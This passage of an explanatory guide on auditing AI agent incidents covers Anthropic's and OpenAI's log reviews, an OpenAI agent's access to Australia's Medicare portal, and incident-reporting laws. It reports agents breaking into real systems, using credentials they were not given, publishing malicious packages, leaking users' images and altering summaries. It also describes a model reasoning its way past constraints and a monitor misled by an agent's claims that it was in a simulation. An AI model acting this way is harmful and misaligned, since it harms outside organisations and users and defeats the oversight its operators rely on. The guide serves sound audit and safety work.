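The intervals show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with each result. They use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

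(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For all seven models together, p is 10/122, or 0.082, and the formula gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails with so few events. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would give a lower limit of about minus 3 per cent.

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent is correct but describes none of the models well. It also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If Mythos 5 had received only 10 of the 122 runs, the same underlying rates would have produced three or four affected runs, or about 3 per cent.

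Other denominators can make the same events look trivial or alarming. Nineteen actions in 212,000 messages is about one in 11,000, but most messages in any run are routine. Dividing 17 actions by 43 runs gives 40 per cent, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of Mythos 5 runs that went wrong. Runs are the right unit for measuring how often an agent left its scope, and the number of actions indicates how much there is to investigate and clean up, but neither count measures severity.

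Comparing the two named models also requires care. If the runs were independent and the conditions equal, chance alone would divide ten affected runs this unevenly only about 2 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). But AISI did not establish that the conditions matched, as The Hacker News points out. The runs were also not independent, because later agents used accounts that earlier ones had left. One agent's decision may therefore have produced several affected runs, and the uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. An auditor should mark every run in which the agent read another agent's notes and recalculate the rate without those runs.

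Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models more fairly, using 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.9 per cent, because they count a single, more serious act and each run began with notes about many failed attempts. They do suggest that the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was real.

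The results are weaker evidence that later models behave better. Mythos 5.1, a newer version, attempted delivery in 0.3 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the lower rates to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent rate is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

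### An evaluator auditing itself

AISI designed the test, detected the incident, defined what counted as an unsanctioned action and wrote the first account. The Decoder argues that a government body is harder to accuse of exaggeration than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had faced that accusation. AISI has no model to sell, but it too has an interest in reporting such behaviour, which its blog post calls "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

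AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it openly acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An outside reviewer should ask who was responsible for revisiting it and what they knew. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems nine days before the runs began, which was a good reason to reconsider.

AISI is giving METR the transcripts and other access for an independent review. In August, the two organisations were still working out its scope. The review should cover the decision to allow open internet access, because a review limited to the transcripts would repeat the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation.

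AISI also worked with Anthropic, which had left the incident out of its September review of its own cases. The two agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and each published a separate analysis. This helps prevent either from controlling the account, but neither is independent, because Anthropic made the model and AISI ran the test.

The follow-up study has a similar but smaller problem. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify what every model had done, including Opus 5. The low rate for Opus 5 may well be accurate, but it needs the same outside check as the AI analysts' work on the Hugging Face transcripts.

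A small company can apply the same principle. The person who wrote the refund agent's instructions should not decide whether the agent breached an implied limit, because any gap in the instructions is partly their mistake. A colleague can decide from the instructions and the transcript, before learning how much money the shop lost.

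## Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews of past logs: looking for earlier incidents

After its July incident, AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for earlier incidents of the same kind. Every containment audit needs a look-back review like this, because the alert or complaint that usually reveals an incident doesn't show whether the same thing happened before. If a payment tool with no cap let the online shop's agent refund £900 in May, the agent could have done the same on any day since the shop installed the tool.

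People affected by an earlier incident may still be using passwords that they don't know were stolen. Reviewers can also use earlier cases to test explanations of the cause. If the shop blames a change made to the system prompt on 1 May, but reviewers find an overpayment in the March logs, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for earlier incidents and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

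The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
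|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used one company's credentials to get further into its systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
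| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. The six in the table are about one in 23,500, which is too rare to find reliably by random sampling.

### The incident that the search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September and said it had notified everyone affected. It explained that it had wanted to publish quickly in July and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look.

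Speed was a reasonable priority, because a slower search would have left three organisations unaware of the break-ins for longer. Anthropic's mistake was to describe the 141,006 runs in July as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which made the list sound complete. In September it described them as runs in which "we believed" Claude could have done so. An auditor should state how they compiled the list of runs and check it against a separate record, such as firewall logs or the test supplier's invoices.

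The January case means the problem started three months earlier than previously known. Anthropic found the case about seven months after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would already have deleted the relevant ones by then.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

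Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began this scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as the way it found them. The scan's new result is that it found nothing else as serious, and the value of that result depends on what share of such cases the scan would catch. Finding the four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the share is high, because a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4), and the people who designed this one knew what the four looked like. An auditor would want people to read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag, and another sample of those that Claude dismissed. The auditor should also ask how many milder cases turned up.

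METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those of the investigation at OpenAI, which covered less than three weeks. METR appears to have published no findings from the inquiry by early November. Its 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's AI research is separate from the inquiry, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

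### How reruns changed the July account

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

Anthropic then restarted the models from points partway through the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model continued in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped in July by chance.

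Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The first report from a review of past logs usually has to come out quickly, so it should describe what the agents did and leave their motives open until someone has tested them.

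### OpenAI's wider search

OpenAI's review also began with the Hugging Face attack. An early update from OpenAI listed four accounts on four outside services that agents had accessed during the attack, and a few more accessed during other evaluations. OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the attack at that point. OpenAI and outside experts were also examining logs from earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the search covered about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) by early October.

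On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. Most had been taken down by then. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains on some consumers' data, after a process meant to remove names and other identifying details. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. A search for break-ins alone could miss a leak like this one, because an agent can upload a file to a public site without breaking into anything.

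The published figures for OpenAI count different things:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | About two dozen | Incidents OpenAI had found, as estimated by one person briefed on the matter |
| 16 September | 6 | Reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published together |
| 25 September | More than 15 | OpenAI-related incidents that anyone had made public since July |
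| 25 September | Dozens | Outside parties that OpenAI said it had notified |
| 26 September | More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified by that date |

The last figure is the most recent. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives its cut-off date, although the news came out on 2 October. The figure counts organisations, so it does not mean that OpenAI found more than 100 incidents. One incident can affect many organisations, and one organisation can be involved in several. What counts as one incident also varies. For example, one of the six reports of 16 September covers 27 summaries that a model had altered.

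Australia's prime minister said OpenAI itself discovered in August that a government health data portal had been broken into in June, but outside researchers uncovered many of the other cases. The AI research nonprofit Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, and found that agents had got past the anti-bot controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI replied that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlapped with cases it was already investigating. An auditor could check this by looking for case files that OpenAI opened before Transluce published. If a case has no such file, the internal search missed it, and the auditor should find out why.

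### Turning a known incident into a search

The auditor works out what record each fact of the known incident would leave in an older log. These records are the indicators, and the table lists some that would suit the Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

| Known fact | Indicator to search for | Cases it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a closed test reached the internet | Outside addresses in transcripts and firewall logs | Runs whose logs are incomplete |
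| One supplier built the affected tests | Every run of that supplier's tests | The same mistake in another supplier's tests |
| Agents used credentials that nobody gave them | Logins with keys that were not part of the task | Misuse of a key that was part of the task |
| Agents uploaded users' images | Uploads to public sites, compared with the files the agents held | Images that an agent changed before uploading |
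| An agent questioned whether its target was real | Passages about this in the reasoning text | Agents that never raised the question |

Auditors can easily overlook the company that supplied a test. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. The Next Web had reported over the summer on breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor, and Google and Meta said publicly that they had found similar behaviour when they searched their own records. If a faulty test came from a supplier, the auditor should ask the supplier which other customers used it, so that those customers can search their records too.

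An agent's reasoning text can mislead an AI model that searches the logs. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. With the reasoning text removed, the monitor flagged about half. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor raised a flag only because the model wrote that it had caused harm, and it did not flag the actions alone. An auditor should therefore search once with the reasoning text and once without it, and combine the results.

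The first search should be broad, even though most of what it flags will be harmless. For the shop, one obvious indicator is any refund above £50. That would miss twenty refunds of £45 to the same customer, so the auditor should also add up the refunds for each customer.

People then read the flagged runs, or a random sample of them if there are too many, along with a random sample of the unflagged runs. The readers should not know which runs the search flagged, because they may look harder for problems in flagged runs. They also need a written definition of what counts as a real incident before they start.

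### Estimating how many cases the search missed

Suppose a company searches 100,000 runs and the search flags 400. People read all 400 and find 40 real incidents. They then read 1,000 of the 99,600 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find 2 more. The sample suggests how many the search missed:

missed = 99,600 × 2/1,000 ≈ 200
total = 40 + 200 = 240
share that the search found = 40/240 ≈ 17%

A company that stopped after reading the flagged runs would have reported 40 incidents when the likely total was about 240.

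The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval (exact binomial) for the share of unflagged runs with an incident is about 0.024 to 0.72 per cent, or about 24 to 720 missed incidents. The company should report this range with the estimate. If the readers had found no incidents in the 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent upper limit would still be about 300 missed incidents, by the rule of three.

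Reading more runs would narrow the range, but choosing the sample better takes less work. Suppose the company is looking only for break-ins to outside systems, and firewall logs that the agents could not alter show that 5,000 of the unflagged runs contacted one. The other 94,600 can't contain such a break-in, so the readers can take their 1,000 runs from the 5,000. If those 5,000 runs include about 200 incidents, the sample should contain about 40. Multiplying by five gives the same estimate of 200, but the range is now about 150 to 270 with the same amount of reading.

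When two groups have searched separately, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose a company finds 30 incidents, outside researchers find 12, and 9 are on both lists. The company found 9 of the researchers' 12, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all incidents, the total is 30 × 12/9 = 40. The two lists together contain 33 incidents, so about 7 are on neither.

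This method assumes that the searches were independent and that both groups counted the same kind of incident over the same period. Both groups will tend to find the most obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An auditor should treat the result as a likely minimum.

### Better searching or worse behaviour

When outside researchers found 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had used, Fortune wrote that the behaviour was more widespread than people had believed. That was a fair conclusion, but a rising count like this is not evidence that the behaviour was becoming more common.

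Publication dates can be especially misleading. OpenAI published its six reports on 16 September but had discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. A chart by publication date would show a jump in September that belongs in May or earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

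The auditor should separate the two explanations by applying the same search to old and new logs, dating each incident by when it happened, and dividing the count by the number of runs in that period. Suppose a company reports 5 incidents among 50,000 runs in one quarter, improves its search, and reports 40 among 100,000 runs in the next. The rate seems to have risen from 1 to 4 per 10,000 runs. If the improved search then finds 20 incidents in the first quarter's logs, the rate was 4 per 10,000 in both quarters and the agents had not become worse.

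Missing data can distort this comparison in either direction. If the company has deleted some older logs, the earlier period will look better than it was. Incidents that leave no mark in the logs until a victim complains make the recent period look better than it was, because recent victims may not have noticed yet.

Anthropic made a comparison of this kind for milder behaviour, using a single AI classifier to search the training records of five models for cases in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way past it. Late in training, the classifier flagged 2.6 per cent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 2.5 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The figures for the other two models were similar. This suggests little change, although the models had trained on different mixes of tasks.

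A fixed test avoids the problem of search effort because every model faces the same situation. In Anthropic's simulated version of a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower rates because those models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The result still suggests that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly. Anthropic believes one likely reason was its decision, which it now calls a mistake, to leave out some training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish.

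Both explanations therefore apply to Anthropic. Its count rose from three to four because it searched better, and one of its models also behaved worse than the others. For OpenAI, the public evidence so far supports only the first explanation. Reuters' sources said the count was rising because staff were finding previously unknown cases in old logs. OpenAI could show whether that is the full explanation by publishing when each incident happened, how it was found and how many agent runs took place each month.

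The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only once it knows about the incident, and that finding out is expensive. A company that searches thoroughly may therefore have more to report than one that barely looks. If managers and regulators treat every rise in the number of reported incidents as a failure, they give companies a reason to stop searching. An auditor should therefore always report that number with how much the company searched.

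## The Medicare portal: telling the people affected and the authorities

When a company searches old logs and finds that its agent broke into someone else's system, it has to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much. OpenAI faced that decision in August 2026, after its review found that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September, almost three months after the access.

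### The sequence of events

The agent was running an unreleased model and had a research task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

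| Date and time in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's staff begin assessing the email |
| 15 September, 17:26 | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency, learns of the incident |
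| 15 September, 18:00 | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI tells a parliamentary hearing that its response was "not good enough" |

Most other accounts date the access to 18 June. Both dates are right, because 04:00 on 19 June in Sydney was 11:00 on 18 June in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days to the notice because it takes the start date in American time and the end date in Australian time. The tabled documents give just under 83 days. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it is a third of a 72-hour reporting deadline, so an auditor should convert every time to one zone before counting.

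### The wait for discovery and the wait for notice

The 83 days consist of two delays with different causes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access (19 June to 12 August), then at least 29 more to report it (12 August to 10 September). The exact split is unknown because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and someone may have seen it earlier.

An auditor should ask what records existed on the day of the incident, before it was discovered, and who was supposed to look at them. OpenAI evidently had the relevant transcript, since a later search found it among what Information Age describes as billions of runs. Nobody could have read them all, so the auditor should ask whether an automatic alert would have caught this one. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training in real time. According to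 KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said this had let it warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. An auditor would want to know whether the 48 hours were counted from the access or from the alert.

The same questions apply to the system's owner. Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have found out without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

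Kwon said OpenAI waited after discovery because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the parties affected. An auditor can test this explanation by listing each fact in the email notice beside the date OpenAI first learned it. If OpenAI knew all of them by 12 August, waiting another 29 days did not help the recipient. OpenAI could have sent an update if it learned something important later, such as on 5 September. The auditor should also find out who decided to wait, who could have overruled them, and whether anyone took into account that the flaw was still open.

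Delay is justified only for as long as it takes to confirm that the access happened, which is usually hours or days. Confirmation matters because a search through billions of runs will flag many harmless ones, and a false alarm can take up days of an agency's time. Services Australia took the portal offline less than six days after OpenAI sent the email, even though nobody read it for the first day and a half. At the same pace, if OpenAI had given notice on 12 August, the agency would have closed the portal about four weeks earlier. During those four weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

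The incident did not come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about the incident, so this doesn't show that he was concealing anything. An audit should establish when senior managers learned of the incident, because a company can't use its best contacts if the people who have them don't know what happened.

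### How the notice travelled

OpenAI sent its five-paragraph email to a public address for reporting security problems, which Services Australia checked once a day. Kwon said that people at OpenAI had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Contacting security staff first is sensible because they can close the flaw, but the sender can't be sure they have seen a message sent to a public inbox. The sender should ask for an acknowledgement, telephone if none arrives within a few hours, and inform the national cyber agency at the same time.

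The wording probably slowed the response too. The email announced a "security vulnerability" that OpenAI had found while reviewing its models' activity. A security team would normally respond to such a message by checking whether the flaw exists, and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that it did. The more urgent news was that OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw. A subject line such as "Our AI agent accessed your server on 18 June" would have made that clear.

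Guardian Australia also reported that OpenAI's legal and security staff had used AI for some of the email's wording and formatting, although a source said people had checked the final version. Kwon had told the hearing he didn't think OpenAI had used AI for the email. Using AI to draft a notice is not a fault in itself, but the auditor should ask which person checked each fact against the logs.

OpenAI's account changed as officials passed it on. OpenAI had written in its email that the model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. On 18 September, a briefing for the minister responsible said there was no evidence that patient records, personal information, credentials "or data were accessed, altered or deleted". The words "or data"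 made the claim much broader than OpenAI's and contradicted what OpenAI had already admitted. Services Australia was still checking its own logs at the time. An auditor should compare every version of a reassurance with the original, because each person who summarises it may drop a qualification.

The briefing rated the incident "low impact", which may well have been right. The prime minister's office heard about it the day after the briefing, nine days after the email. Services Australia's chief information security officer also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay in publishing can protect a system until someone repairs it. But if the recipient asks for the delay, the audit should record who asked, why and until when. Otherwise, readers may blame the company for all of it.

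Sources date the first contact with OpenAI differently, depending on what they count. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says Services Australia first contacted OpenAI on 22 September, but the tabled documents record discussions between them on 19 September, and ASD had approached OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September. A call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was arranged for 22 September.

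### What to say before the facts are complete

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now intends to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. Since 2018, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has normally given organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and has let them supply the information in phases if they don't have it all.

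A first notice should cover six things: what the agent reached, when, which system did it, what is still unknown, what the recipient should check, and a named person to contact. Listing the unknowns shows the recipient where to look and keeps a later correction from looking like a concealed fact, though a nervous company will want to leave them out.

Suppose the online shop finds that its refund agent opened other people's records on a courier's booking site. The shop telephones the courier's security desk and then sends this:

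> Our AI customer-support agent opened delivery records on your booking site without permission on 14 May, between 09:12 and 09:20 UK time. We found this in our logs at 13:50 today and removed the agent's access to your site at 14:05. The agent used our business account to open at least 37 records containing names and addresses, and it created one collection booking. We attach the network addresses and the time of each request. We have no logs from before 1 May, so we do not know whether the agent did this earlier. We also do not know whether it copied the records anywhere. Please save your access logs for our account since 1 March, and check what else the agent opened and whether other customers' accounts can open the same records. Priya Shah, our operations manager, is available day and night on the number below. We will write again by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

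The words "at least" matter, because the courier may find more. If the shop adds that it found no evidence of copying, it should say which logs it searched, because "no evidence" may otherwise mean only that nobody has looked.

The courier should normally tell the 37 people, because it knows who they are and has a relationship with them. The shop should give the courier the list and agree with it in writing who will contact them and by when. Otherwise, each company may assume the other has done it.

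### What Australia's inquiries have added

The known extent of the activity has grown. In September, Albanese named three other websites the agent might have interacted with, and Marles said those interactions appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. OpenAI is reviewing runs as far back as November 2025, so the number may change again.

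The government also commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting thresholds and pathways, information-sharing within government, and the duties of AI companies. On 10 November, Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release its findings. Marles said the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a break-in the agency didn't notice, and outsiders can't check it without the report.

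News reports disagreed about whether the announcement created a reporting duty. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will make immediate reporting mandatory, which matches what ministers said they intended. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommended that officials consider mandatory reporting, and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and until parliament passes it, an auditor should describe the duty as proposed.

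The Australian Federal Police said they had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says that the agent broke no current law, but the police's reason for not investigating doesn't establish that.

### Reporting laws in the United States and Europe

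California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises that risk | A definition close to California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
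| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |
| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description | In the code: dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the response |
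| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Powers | SB 53 gives the Office no power of its own to demand records; the Attorney General can sue | The office can make rules; the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate the model and impose fines |

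Illinois has a separate measure, SB 315. A company that operates in several states should check the enacted text of SB 315 for its trigger and deadline, because California and New York use similar definitions but set very different deadlines.

The Medicare access would probably not have triggered a report under the Californian or New York definitions. It caused no known injury, and California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agent got past Services Australia's restrictions, but nobody has published evidence that it deceived OpenAI in the way the definition requires.

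It is less clear how the European rules apply. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and a break-in at a European government portal might count as one. But this agent ran on an unreleased model, and the Act, unlike SB 53, which has provisions on internal use, generally excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market.

If the access had qualified, OpenAI would have missed all these deadlines by taking 29 days. Counting from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August for a cybersecurity breach under the European code, and 27 August in California. None of the three regimes would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, because the reports go to the regulator. A company can therefore meet its legal duty while the owner of the damaged system still doesn't know about the incident, so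 the auditor should record notice to the authorities separately from notice to each affected party.

### Short reports and the case for a public investigator

A common objection to these laws is that they produce summaries nobody can verify. Under California's SB 53, the company decides whether an incident qualifies and then writes "a short and plain statement". The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only an annual summary with identifying details removed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts by asking for more, but an official who receives one paragraph has no comparable way to check it.

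A short form is reasonable for the first few days, because a first report is meant to be an early warning and a long form would slow it down. The European code then asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Together with the Commission's power to demand documents, these reports give European officials access to far more information than California officials have, although European officials still depend on the company to report the incident in the first place.

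Other people want an investigator that doesn't need the company's permission. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, based on bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB chooses which accidents to examine in depth, can compel evidence, and publishes the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI incidents could examine the operator's decisions as well as the agent's conduct, which the voluntary investigation at OpenAI could not do.

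Australia's plan would instead create a regulator that can impose penalties and have the country's AI Safety Institute independently assess models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked for clear requirements for what people who investigate serious incidents must be able to do. This is a practical gap, since very few people outside the AI companies have read transcripts on this scale.

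Cost is one limit on what a public body could investigate. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own review of past logs, and even METR and Redwood's short investigation depended on free credits from the company. No public investigator could spend on that scale for each organisation that OpenAI has notified. The NTSB doesn't investigate every road crash, and a small body could likewise take only a few serious cases a year. It could charge the computing costs to the company involved.

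Secrecy is harder to deal with. Incident records can contain users' data, details of unreleased models and flaws that other attackers could use, so a public body would have to withhold some of this. Government ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. Australia hasn't published its review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The investigator's legal mandate should therefore require it to publish a version of every report and give a reason for each omission.

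Fear of liability already makes companies less candid, and compulsory investigation could also add to that fear, especially if prosecutors could use what engineers said. One Australian recommendation is for officials to explore protections for companies that report early, including near misses, and another is for them to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A company that expects prosecution has reason to have its lawyers control every sentence of a first notice.

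There is some evidence that companies will cooperate voluntarily. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with the board's inquiry into a 2023 theft of government emails, and the resulting report was highly critical of the company. The board was also easy to remove because it rested on an executive order. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, during another investigation.

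The worry about candour is convincing for interviews but much weaker for logs. Engineers can choose to say less, but the log of an agent's run already exists when the investigator arrives, unless someone has deleted it. An investigator could therefore protect what staff say, as aviation investigators do, and still have the power to order a company to preserve its logs and hand them over.

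## How to write the findings, with a worked example

A first notice to an affected company can be a few sentences long, but the written findings that follow have to let a reader check every claim and decide what to repair. No standard yet covers findings about AI agents, so the best model comes from government auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, publishes standards known as the Yellow Book. The latest revision, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits (reviews of how well a programme works) that began on or after 15 December 2025. It doesn't bind private companies, but its rules for findings suit an agent incident well.

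### The four elements of a finding

GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the Yellow Book on evidence and findings, defines four elements:

- Criteria are what should have happened, according to a law, contract, policy or normal business practice.
- The condition is what the auditor found.
- The cause is whatever explains the difference between the two.
- The effect is the consequence of that difference, including harm that could still follow.

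IDI, which supports state audit offices around the world, uses the same structure in its handbook (IDI, 2025). Auditors compare the criteria with the condition, then determine cause and effect.

Auditors get the cause wrong more often than any other element of a finding. Giving "the agent malfunctioned" as the cause only repeats the condition. In GAO's example, an organisation breaks a law because it designed a control badly, so the breach is the finding and the faulty control is its cause. Likewise, in an agent audit, what the agent did belongs under condition, and the control that should have stopped it belongs under cause.

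A finding doesn't always need all four elements. If a manager asks only whether the agent is still running, the condition is enough. After an incident, readers usually need the other three as well.

### What air-accident reports add

*ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), lists four parts of the final report on an air accident: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions include the causes, the contributing factors or both. American investigators call their conclusion the "probable cause", a useful way to admit that they could be wrong.

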